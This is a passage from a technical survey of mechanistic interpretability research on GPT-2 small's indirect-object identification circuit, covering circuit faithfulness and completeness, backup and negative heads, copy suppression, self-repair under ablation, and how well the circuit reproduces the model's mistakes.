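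Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, reached a compatible result by analyzing the weights. They took the matrix that determines what an S-inhibition head writes and split it into 64 components, each of which can write along only one direction in the residual stream. Pushing the output of head 8.10 one way along a single component's direction made name mover head 9.9 attend less to the first name in the sentence, and pushing it the other way made 9.9 attend less to the second. This happened whether or not the suppressed name was the repeated one. The direction came from the weights and contained nothing about the particular names, so it must act on their order.

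*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) likewise describes the main signal as an instruction not to attend to the first or the second name. This is narrower than the three-step rule, which drops every repeated name and so would also work for a sentence about three people in which two names occur twice. A signal that chooses between two positions can rule out only one of them. The two procedures always give the same answer on the 15 templates, so GPT-2 small's high accuracy there doesn't show that it follows the three-step rule.

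*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that the larger GPT-2 medium uses similar heads for a task about coloured objects. It concludes that part of the circuit is a general way of copying one item from a list of candidates, whether or not they are people. The inhibition heads rule out some candidates, and the mover heads copy from those that remain.

### The size and faithfulness of the circuit

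The circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues usually give a smaller figure, 1.1%, because they count each head separately at each token position. A sentence of about 16 tokens has some 2,300 head-position pairs, and they count each head in the circuit only at the position where the circuit uses it.

To measure the circuit's faithfulness, the researchers replaced the output of every head-position pair outside the circuit with its average over three-name sentences that used the same template. The templates had to match because a position that holds a verb in one may hold a conjunction in another. With only the circuit intact, the mean logit difference between the right and wrong names was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. The right name was therefore about 22 times as likely as the wrong one, compared with about 35 times in the full model.

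The experiment tested less of the network than the 1.1% figure might suggest, because the MLP layers, the layer norms and the embedding all ran as usual. The heads in the circuit could also influence one another through any connection, not just those that path patching had identified. The 87% is therefore evidence that these heads are nearly enough when the components other than attention heads run normally, but it is weaker evidence for the route described above.

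Wang and colleagues also tested a circuit with half as many heads, which did even better. They left out the backup and negative heads, along with heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, and the remaining 13 came within 0.1 of the full model's score, or about 97% of it. They still preferred the larger circuit because it matched the model better in some tests where they removed heads from both the circuit and the model.

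The number of heads needed also depends on the effect they must produce. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that swapping the outputs of three heads at the final position was enough to switch GPT-2 small's answer in over 90% of cases, while five models with the same architecture and similar accuracy needed only two.

### Repeating both names

If GPT-2 small finds the answer by avoiding a repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about the indirect object, as in "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". Mary is still the sensible answer, but both names now occur twice.

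An extra sentence might disrupt the model's prediction for other reasons, so a control experiment added a sentence about John instead. John then occurs three times and Mary once.

| Sentences | Mean logit difference | Average probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

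Adding a sentence that mentioned the subject again slightly helped the model, while adding one that mentioned the indirect object again made errors more than 30 times as common as in the original sentences. The extra sentence itself therefore didn't cause the errors. This is good evidence that GPT-2 small relies on repetition to tell the names apart.

The test is also evidence that the three-step rule is an incomplete description. When both names are repeated, the rule drops both and leaves none to output. With no other information, the model should do no better than chance, but it still preferred the right name about 77% of the time. Wang and colleagues saw that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", but they could not fully explain the result. According to *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024),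 the name mover heads still attend mainly to the indirect object in sentences of this kind, so something earlier in the network must still favour it. Wang and colleagues also concede that someone with no knowledge of the circuit could have found these examples with enough effort.

### What the circuit leaves unexplained

Wang and colleagues focused on attention heads because only heads move information between positions, but the MLP layers matter too. Replacing the first MLP layer's output with its average made GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name. Researchers often treat this layer as an extension of the embedding, because most heads use each token only after this layer has processed it.

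Wang and colleagues found that removing any one of the other eleven MLP layers had little effect. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found the same pattern after further training on indirect-object sentences. Removing all eleven at once, however, lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1. Several layers may be able to do the same job, or each may make a small contribution the model can do without. Removing so many layers may also give the later heads inputs unlike any they normally receive. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so the small individual effects can't show that the MLP layers are irrelevant.

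The layer norms are another gap. They rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, and again before the unembedding, so one head's effect on the logits depends partly on what the other heads have written to the stream. Wang and colleagues ignored the final rescaling when they compared the name mover heads' attention with their output, after finding that approximate corrections were complicated and gave similar results.

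Wang and colleagues also did not work out why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", which receives 51% of their attention on average. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 affect this attention through the keys, but their own attention is spread over several tokens. Head 5.8, for example, gives less than 10% of its attention to "went". Wang and colleagues suggest that these three heads strengthen the position signal, but do not show how. In the addition network, by contrast, a short formula describes each head's attention almost exactly. Without a comparable account of the S-inhibition heads, researchers can't use the circuit to predict which sentences GPT-2 small will get wrong when both names are repeated.

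## Attention heads that take over when others are removed

When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions that carry the addition network's sines and cosines, the network did worse than guessing. Wang and colleagues similarly ablated all three of GPT-2 small's name mover heads, which copy "Mary" to the output. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. The right name was still about 29 times as likely as the wrong one, down from about 35 times in the intact model.

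Some of the remaining heads had changed their outputs, which made up for most of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and it requires components that come after the removed ones. In the addition network, only the output weights come after the neurons, so nothing could have responded to the loss of the ten directions. GPT-2 small has two more layers after the one containing name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9.

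Self-repair makes it hard to decide what belongs in a circuit. The heads that take over may be a hidden part of how GPT-2 small normally does the task, or they may take on this role only because a researcher removed other heads.

### Backup heads and negative heads

With the name mover heads gone, Wang and colleagues repeated their path patching to see which heads now affected the logits directly. They set aside heads that already had another role in the circuit and kept the eight whose effect was above 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary. These are the backup name mover heads. In the intact model, they behave in several different ways:

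| Heads | Where they mainly attend | What they copy |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | "Mary", like the name mover heads | "Mary" |
| 10.2, 11.9 | "Mary" and the first "John" equally | Both names |
| 11.2 | First "John" | Mostly "John" |
| 9.7 | Second "John" | "John" |

Only half of them resemble name mover heads before the removal, and two favour the wrong name.

The two negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower the score of whatever they attend to. Wang and colleagues calculated from the weights how these heads would affect the score of a single name. In 98% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the heads lowered most, compared with 12% for an average head. After the name mover heads were removed, 11.10 pushed less against "Mary" and 10.7 slightly favoured it. Part of the recovery therefore came from weaker suppression rather than new copying.

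### Why a faithful circuit can be incomplete

Wang and colleagues use an imaginary network to show why measuring faithfulness doesn't reveal this kind of redundancy. The network contains two identical circuits, A and B, and gives the right answer if either one works. Circuit A alone reproduces the network's output, so it is fully faithful, but a description that includes only A leaves out B. The omission shows up when a researcher removes A from both the description and the network, because the network still works using B and the description has no circuit left.

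Completeness generalizes this test. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only circuit C is running, and let M be the full model. C∖K is what remains of C after the removal of a set of heads K. Then

incompleteness of C for the set K = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

A complete circuit has a low score for every subset K of its heads. In the example, suppose the logit difference is 3 when the network works and 0 when it doesn't. Removing A then gives a score of |0 − 3| = 3.

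Minimality is a check for the opposite mistake, including heads that do nothing. For every head v in the circuit, there must be some set K of other heads for which this score is high:

minimality of v = |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

The set K is needed because a circuit can have redundant parts. If a circuit contains both A and B, removing one part of A has no effect while B still works, but destroys the behaviour if B has already been removed.

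All 26 heads in the GPT-2 circuit passed the minimality test, but the standard was low. For each head, Wang and colleagues could choose a favourable set K of other circuit heads to remove first, and they accepted any change of at least 1% of the original logit difference. Removing induction head 5.5 after the other three induction heads lowered the logit difference from 2.12 to 0.97. Removing backup head 9.0 or 11.9 lowered it only from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after the name mover and negative heads had been removed.

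The circuit did worse on completeness. Its 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model left only small gaps between the two. The third method, a greedy search, built a set one head at a time, each time adding the most damaging of ten randomly drawn heads. It found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. After those removals, the circuit and the model differed almost as much as the intact model differs from one that picks between the two names at random.

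One set from the greedy search contains two name mover heads, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The other sets are similar mixtures, so they reveal little about what the circuit is missing.

Although the 13-head circuit without backup or negative heads is slightly more faithful than the full circuit, it failed even when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class. The model did much better than this circuit after the same removals. Adding the backup heads fixed these failures, as one would expect, since Wang and colleagues had found those heads by removing a whole class. When greedy search chose which heads to remove, however, the two circuits did about equally badly. The full circuit covers the redundancy Wang and colleagues knew about, but the greedy results suggest that it misses other interactions.

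### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explained what negative head 10.7 does in ordinary text. For example, given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict "love" as the next word because it has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the score for repeating it, which leaves more probability for "war".

The weights support this account. For 95.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, head 10.7 matches a prediction of the token most strongly with an occurrence of that same token. For 84.7%, the token is among the ten whose scores the head lowers most when attending to it.

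McDougall and colleagues then tested how much of the head's effect this rule covers. They let the head act only on the 5% of earlier tokens that the network was predicting most strongly, and only by lowering the scores of those tokens. They measured how far this moved the network's output probabilities from normal, and compared the result with the shift from removing the head's direct effect altogether:

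effect explained = 1 − (shift with only copy suppression left) ÷ (shift with the direct effect removed)

The result was 76.9%, averaged over a large collection of web text. This is strong evidence for the rule because the text covers far more than sentences about Mary and John, but the rule leaves almost a quarter of the direct effect unexplained.

Copy suppression produces self-repair without a separate mechanism for responding to ablation. Head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its score because the name mover heads promote it. When the name mover heads are removed, there is less to suppress, so head 10.7 lowers the score of "Mary" by less. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's direct effect on the logit difference changed after the ablation, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change.

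When the name mover heads copy "Mary", the negative heads attend to "Mary" more and the backup heads attend to it less. After the ablation, the backup heads attend to "Mary" again and copy it. McDougall and colleagues found this pattern in the weights that connect the heads, but they couldn't identify the signal that reduces the backup heads' attention to "Mary". When they removed the part of the name mover heads' output that directly promotes "Mary", most backup heads hardly responded, so these heads must depend on something else in that output.

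Wang and colleagues suggested that negative heads help GPT-2 small hedge, because confident mistakes produce a high training loss. McDougall and colleagues found that removing head 10.7's direct effect changed the model from overconfident to underconfident, which fits this suggestion. They caution that better calibration could be a side effect of suppressing naive copying.

### Self-repair without dropout

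Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network at each step. A network trained this way does better if it still works without any one part.

*The Hydra Effect* tested a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts and measured how much every later layer then contributed to the model's top answer.

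In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less after an ablation. At middle depths, the attention and MLP responses together made up for about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from the MLP layers, and the size of the removed contribution explained 92% of the variance in the compensation.

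The study describes two mechanisms that could hide the effect of removing part of a network. In erasure, a later part always subtracts whatever an earlier part adds, so the output is the same with or without the earlier part. In self-repair proper, the later part contributes nothing until the earlier part fails, and then supplies the missing amount. The reduced suppression in late MLP layers resembles erasure, while the increased contribution of attention layer 20 looks more like self-repair proper.

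Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads and general text, using models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They defined self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the right answer's logit and the change in the removed head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads in all these families, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better after losing a useful head.

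Some of this repair comes from layer norm, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so layer norm enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the right answer's logit is 15, of which one head supplies 0.5, and removing that head enlarges the rest by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02, or 14.79, so it drops by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other head or neuron has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that layer norm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as a rough guide.

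The same rescaling matters less for a difference between two logits. With a logit difference of 3.56 instead of the logit of 15, it would offset only 0.06 of the lost 0.5. Layer norm is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that GPT-2 small still gives "Mary" the higher logit.

Rushing and Nanda also traced some repair to individual neurons that partly cancel a head's output and stop when the head is removed. They call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each layer, a single neuron in the last layer often made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect. The neurons responsible vary between prompts. In one Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

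Self-repair does not require dropout. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, in a weaker form, in Pythia models trained without dropout. Because these are different models, dropout may still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2 small.

Rushing and Nanda tentatively propose that each layer improves on a running guess. Several heads can then do the same job, and the output of the first to do it signals that the others aren't needed. In support, they report that the backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text when no heads are removed. These heads also begin to copy names in indirect-object sentences when given the residual stream that the name mover heads normally receive. But previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have such substitutes, so the proposal can't cover the whole network.

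### Searching for dormant heads

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat backup heads as a real but dormant branch of the circuit. On their sentences, removing the three name mover heads lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing both these and the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the two groups' separate effects, as one would expect if each group partly compensates for the loss of the other.

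One paper proves that measurements of single heads in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup head from a head that does nothing. Its method therefore ablates each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name mover heads removed, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. Given a backup head and another head chosen at random, the method ranks the backup head higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for chance.

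The backup heads respond specifically to the removal of the name mover heads. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, causing about as much damage, their method ranked the backup heads no better than chance. Holding layer norm fixed made the pattern clearer, which is further evidence that rescaling doesn't cause it.

The 94% figure is less independent than it looks, because Wang and colleagues also identified the backup heads by their effect after the name mover heads were removed. Two further experiments are more informative. In the first, Gong and colleagues removed the name mover heads but held the heads their method had selected at their original outputs. The logit difference fell sharply, so the repair depends on changes in those heads. In the second, adding the selected heads to a circuit that lacked them reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

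These experiments still don't show that the heads are dormant, because they compare only two states, with the name mover heads and without them. A head that switches on after a failure can give the same two results as one that always works against the name mover heads. The difference appears only at intermediate strengths, as in this invented example:

| Strength of the name mover signal | Output of a head that switches on | Output of a head that always responds in proportion |
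|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 1 |

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) measured these intermediate strengths in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that much apparent self-repair is an opposition between parts that is already active in the intact model, and that removing one part only reveals it.

They work with pairs of prompts that have opposite answers. For indirect-object identification, the two prompts are the same sentence with the names exchanged. Suppose some quantity inside the network has the value a on the first prompt and a′ on the second. Its midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and its contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Setting the quantity to a new value v during the first prompt gives a dose

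λ = 2(m − v) ÷ Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the quantity unchanged, and a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it favours neither answer. A dose of −1 replaces it with its value from the other prompt.

For example, suppose the quantity is 5 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, so the midpoint is 3. If 3 is also the average over all prompts, mean ablation gives a dose of 0. Setting the quantity to zero gives a dose of −1.5 on the first prompt, which is more than a complete reversal, and 1.5 on the second, which exaggerates the original signal. Resample ablation gives 1 or −1, depending on which kind of prompt supplies the replacement. The three methods therefore apply quite different doses, even if an experimenter thinks of them all as "removing" the quantity, and the doses can also vary between prompts.

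To measure the response of a later part r, Ahmad and colleagues hold the earlier part at some dose and then replace r's output with its value on the partner prompt, at the matching dose. The resulting fall in the right answer's lead is r's contribution, E. They found that it roughly follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what r contributes when the earlier part favours neither answer, and the slope γ is how strongly r's contribution depends on the earlier part. If γ is negative, r contributes more as the earlier signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call r a counterweight. If γ is positive, r is a relay, which passes the signal on. A part that switched on only after a failure would produce a flat line with a sudden rise.

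Ahmad and colleagues ran their main experiment with true-or-false questions on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers fitted lines to the responses of 81 later neurons and other directions that these neurons could influence, using doses of 1, 0 and −1. Of the 81 lines, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. At two new doses, ½ and −½, the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance in the responses, depending on the model.

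The fit is stronger evidence for a smooth response than for an exactly straight one. Simple curves predicted the new measurements better than the lines did, although the curvature was small. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses levelled off and the lines no longer fit. The parts came from a list that Ahmad and colleagues had chosen for their links to words such as "true" and "wrong", so the share of counterweights may not be typical of the whole network.

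### The dose test on GPT-2 small

For GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 on 300 pairs of sentences. Ten heads on their list come in later layers and could respond:

| Head | Role | Slope | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative | −0.886 | Follows the line |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Follows the line |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Follows the line |
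| 11.6 | Not in the original circuit | −0.058 | Follows the line |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Follows the line |
| 11.10 | Negative | −0.035 | Curved |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Follows the line |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Follows the line |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No clear response |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No clear response |

Seven of the ten heads follow the line, all with negative slopes. Head 11.10 looked like an exception, but it receives much of the name mover signal through head 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues also controlled 10.7, the response of 11.10 became nearly linear and its slope almost quadrupled.

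The evidence is strongest for head 10.7, whose slope is seven times the next largest and makes up about 71% of the combined slopes of the seven heads. This agrees with earlier work on copy suppression, in which the same head always suppresses whatever the network is about to copy. Name mover head 10.0 also has a negative slope, even though Wang and colleagues count it among the heads that need replacing. It seems to partly back up the two earlier name mover heads, so main and backup heads aren't sharply distinct.

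The case is much weaker for the backup heads. Only four of the eight follow the line. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the name mover heads under study, so the experiment couldn't affect them, and 10.1 and 10.6 showed no clear response. Of the four backup heads that most resemble name mover heads in the intact model, only 10.10 has a reliable slope, and that slope is one of the smallest. With a different choice of reference runs, all ten heads had reliable slopes, but the lines were less accurate at the new doses.

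Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out what they call genuine gating, in which a part has almost no link to the earlier signal in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. Their general claim that compensation is a standing response therefore goes beyond their evidence on this circuit.

For both name mover heads, mean ablation gives a typical dose close to 0, as desired. But for head 9.6, 40% of the sentence pairs receive a dose outside the range from −1 to 1, where the linear account no longer holds. These extreme doses may have caused some of the backup behaviour that Wang and colleagues saw.

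### Whether backup heads belong to the algorithm

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows how much results can depend on how a head's effect is measured. The paper uses two measures, which differ when a head's effect depends on what other heads are doing. Backup head 10.10 ranks fourth on one measure and twentieth on the other. Five of the eight backup heads show a pattern that suggests compensation, but this pattern doesn't predict which of them respond when the name mover heads are removed.

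The negative heads and some of the backup heads have a link to the name mover heads that is active in the intact model. This link affects how strongly GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" in ordinary sentences, so a full account of the network's parts has to include it. The choice between calling it a hidden part and calling it a product of the test is therefore misleading. The test makes it look like a spare part that turns on only after a failure, because comparing only the intact and ablated models doesn't show the response in between.

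The three-step rule, by contrast, needs none of these heads. It gives the answer "Mary" but not how strongly the model prefers it. The model usually chooses "Mary" with or without its name mover heads, so the rule can describe the answers well while leaving out heads that help set the logit difference. This omission matters for faithfulness and completeness because both use the logit difference to compare the circuit with the model.

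It is still unclear whether heads 9.0, 9.7, 10.1 and 10.6 always respond to changes in the name mover heads' signal or normally lie dormant. Ordinary sentences could help to settle this, because the name mover heads respond more strongly to some than to others. If a backup head always responds to their signal, it should copy "Mary" more in sentences where the signal is weak, even when no heads have been removed. A dormant head should stay inactive until the signal falls below some threshold, which may never happen outside an experiment.

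## What the indirect-object circuit misses on single prompts

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by comparing averages over many sentences, and errors can cancel in an average, as they did in the toy network. Suppose there are only two prompts, with these logit differences:

| Prompt | GPT-2 small | Circuit | Circuit as a share of GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −200% |
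| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | −87.5% |

Faithfulness is 100%, even though GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on the second prompt and the circuit prefers the right one. Calculating the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives −87.5% from the same four numbers.

Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that the order of averaging matters for the real circuit too. Wang and colleagues averaged before taking the percentage, and taking each prompt's percentage first gave substantially higher scores. Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The extreme scores occur when GPT-2 small assigns the two names nearly equal probability, because the measure then divides by a number close to zero.

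In the same year, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which the circuit does worst. They compared the probabilities that the circuit and GPT-2 small assign to every possible next word, using a measure of divergence that is zero for a perfect match. Across a million pairings of a prompt with a replacement sentence, the divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. The worst cases often involved a romantic object, a kiss or a necklace. Some of the mismatch probably has little to do with names, because the replacement sentences could mention a different object and place. But the three-step rule ignores the object, so this pattern suggests that the rule leaves something out.

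### Agreement on right and wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues applied their two agreement scores to the GPT-2 small circuit. Correct agreement is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives, and error agreement is the share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit also gives. Error agreement is undefined for the addition network because it gets every sum right.

Each prompt contains only two names, so picking one at random would score about 50% on both measures. The three-step rule always gives the right name on these sentences, so it would score 100% on correct agreement and 0% on error agreement.

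In 100,000 new sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 884 times. Zhang and colleagues tested circuits on all 884 of these and on 10,000 of the others. Besides the published circuit, they tested circuits from three automated methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time as long as the output hardly changes, EAP-IG estimates each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns during training which connections to keep. These are the results under mean ablation:

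| Circuit | Size | Normalized faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Normalized faithfulness rescales the average logit difference so that the full model scores 1 and an empty circuit, with everything ablated, scores 0. A score above 1 means that the circuit's average logit difference in favor of the right name is larger than GPT-2 small's.

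By this measure the published circuit is close to perfect, but it gives the right name on about 85% of the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. At these rates it would also give the wrong name in roughly 630 of the 100,000 sentences, about 500 of which GPT-2 small gets right. The circuit and the model therefore have similar error rates but mostly fail on different sentences. The circuit agrees with GPT-2 small on 98.8% of the sentences, but a method that always gave the right name would agree on 99.1%, so overall agreement is almost no help in judging whether a circuit explains the model's mistakes.

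The automated methods had a better chance of capturing the model's mistakes because all three are designed to match its full output, including wrong answers. EAP-IG did best, but its circuit still misses more than half of the errors, even though it keeps about a fifth of the connections in GPT-2 small.

Narrow margins explain very little of the gap between the published circuit's agreement with GPT-2 small's right answers and its agreement with the model's mistakes. A small disturbance could reverse an answer given by a narrow margin, so Zhang and colleagues paired mistakes with right answers that the model gave by similar margins. They could match 805 of the 884 mistakes. On these pairs, the circuit agreed with 94.9% of the right answers and 14.8% of the wrong ones.

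Error agreement can be higher on other tasks. When a small model predicted the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its right answers.

### Recovering the missing mistakes

In a follow-up with ACDC, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small's mistakes half of the total weight in the search. This raised error agreement from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered correct agreement from 98.7% to 91.0%. A search on 500 mistakes and 500 right answers gave similar results. Changing the replacement values to suit the mistakes also raised error agreement, but simply adding a constant to the repeated name's score worked at least as well.

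Extending the published circuit was more successful. The search chose from 3,574 head-position pairs. It rewarded additions that reproduced GPT-2 small's mistakes, and it penalized large extensions and any substantial loss of correct agreement. The final version added 63 pairs to the original 26 heads.

GPT-2 small got 225 of 26,000 fresh prompts wrong. On this set, the additions raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered correct agreement by 0.41 percentage points, from 99.34% to 98.93%. The circuit matched 137 more of GPT-2's mistakes but 106 fewer of its right answers, so total agreement rose by only 31 prompts. On another 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the 0.5 that the researchers had allowed during the search.

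Two controls show that the extension did more than make the circuit less accurate. Random extensions with a similar structure reached error agreement of 17% to 41%. A constant push towards the repeated name, strong enough to lower correct agreement as much as the extension did, reached only 20%. The added heads must therefore carry information about which sentences GPT-2 small gets wrong.

### How a bone changes the answer

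One prompt that Zhang and colleagues traced is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is "Sara", but GPT-2 small ranks "Courtney" higher. The published circuit gives "Sara", while the extended circuit makes the same mistake as GPT-2 small.

In the extended circuit, added heads bring in information from the object, "bone", which changes how the S-inhibition heads read the second "Courtney". The S-inhibition heads normally steer the name mover heads away from the repeated name, but here their altered output makes the name mover heads attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

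To test this route, Zhang and colleagues took the part of the S-inhibition heads' output that comes from the second mention of the repeated name and fed the changed version into the queries of the published circuit's name-copying heads. This was enough to produce GPT-2 small's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 recovered mistakes. The published circuit contains heads that can make these mistakes but lacks some of the inputs that cause them.

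To test the role of the object, they then left the prompt unchanged but replaced what the added heads retrieved from the object's position with what the same heads would retrieve if the object were "snack". This restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the swap while holding the S-inhibition heads at their earlier outputs, 68 of these corrections disappeared. Most of the object's influence therefore passes through the S-inhibition heads, though a good part takes other routes. The experiment doesn't show which property of a bone matters.

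A second route begins at the right name. Five heads in the first layer change how the network represents that name, which alters the keys that later heads use to find it. The published circuit includes two of these five heads, but only at the second mention of the subject. In a sentence where the right answer is "Katie", the name mover heads retrieve "Katie" less and the negative name mover heads retrieve it more, and both changes favour the wrong name, "Vanessa". Inserting only the altered keys into the published circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 mistakes. Wang and colleagues had not searched this route.

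The object also affects how often GPT-2 small names the right person. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested the model on 300 prompts with eight objects. When the object was "the keys", the model failed on 42 of 45 prompts, compared with 19 of the other 255. In five runs with different random prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%.

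These failures aren't directly comparable with the 884 mistakes, because Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted any first word other than the right name as a failure. A continuation such as "the keys to the house" would count, even if GPT-2 small still preferred the right name to the wrong one. The researchers also did not find what caused the failures. The internal feature most strongly associated with failure responds to the word "keys", but removing it lowered accuracy on those prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%.

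### How much the score depends on the test

The published circuit scores 0.956 under mean ablation. When Zhang and colleagues used resampling instead, the same 26 heads scored 0.644. They also tried optimal ablation, which replaces each missing part with a constant trained to keep the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's.

| Replacement for the missing heads | Normalized faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
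|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Value from another sentence | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Trained constant | 0.906 | 100.0% | 10.0% |

The higher error agreement under resampling is misleading. In 100,000 sentences, the circuit would reproduce about 360 of GPT-2 small's mistakes but add about 8,700 of its own. Values from an unrelated sentence probably disturb the circuit enough to reverse many answers, and some reversals match the model's mistakes by chance. A rise in error agreement is therefore informative only if correct agreement stays high.

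Faithfulness depends on several choices, including the type of replacement. Miller and colleagues varied three of them for the published circuit: whether to use mean or resample ablation, whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, and whether to limit each head to its assigned position. Depending on the combination, faithfulness ranged from below 0% to above 100%. It was lower with resampling than with mean ablation, lower when positions were ignored, and much higher when connections were ablated instead of whole heads.

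The test that best fits the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it ablates connections at specific token positions. Its median score was well over 100%, compared with the 87% they originally reported. A score above 100% means that the circuit gives the right name a larger advantage than the full model does, so the higher score isn't better.

Miller and colleagues found that averaging over more sentences gave higher faithfulness scores. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven sentences per template. Zhang and colleagues used 128, which may be one reason that their score of 0.956 is higher than 87%, though they also defined the score differently. Faithfulness was also higher for sentences that mention the repeated name first. Miller and colleagues point out that with a different test, Wang and colleagues might have included different connections and arrived at a different algorithm.

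### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Automated searches use faithfulness to decide which circuit to keep, so an unreliable score can lead them to reject a better circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored faithfulness by how close a circuit's output probabilities were to the model's on 100 prompts. They measured behaviour on 100 other prompts, usually as the share of the model's answers that the circuit reproduced. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on behaviour.

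They first made variants of published circuits by swapping some of their parts for others from the same model. For the GPT-2 small circuit, ranking the variants by faithfulness put 6.1% of pairs in the wrong order under resampling, 19.5% under zero ablation and 24.7% under mean ablation. In those pairs, the higher-ranked circuit reproduced on average 2.8, 15.0 and 6.3 percentage points fewer of the model's answers, respectively.

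Circuits from automated searches had the same problem. On four language-model tasks, including indirect-object identification, faithfulness under resampling misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of the circuit pairs, depending on the search method. The average loss was small, between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points, which means many of these errors involved circuits of similar quality.

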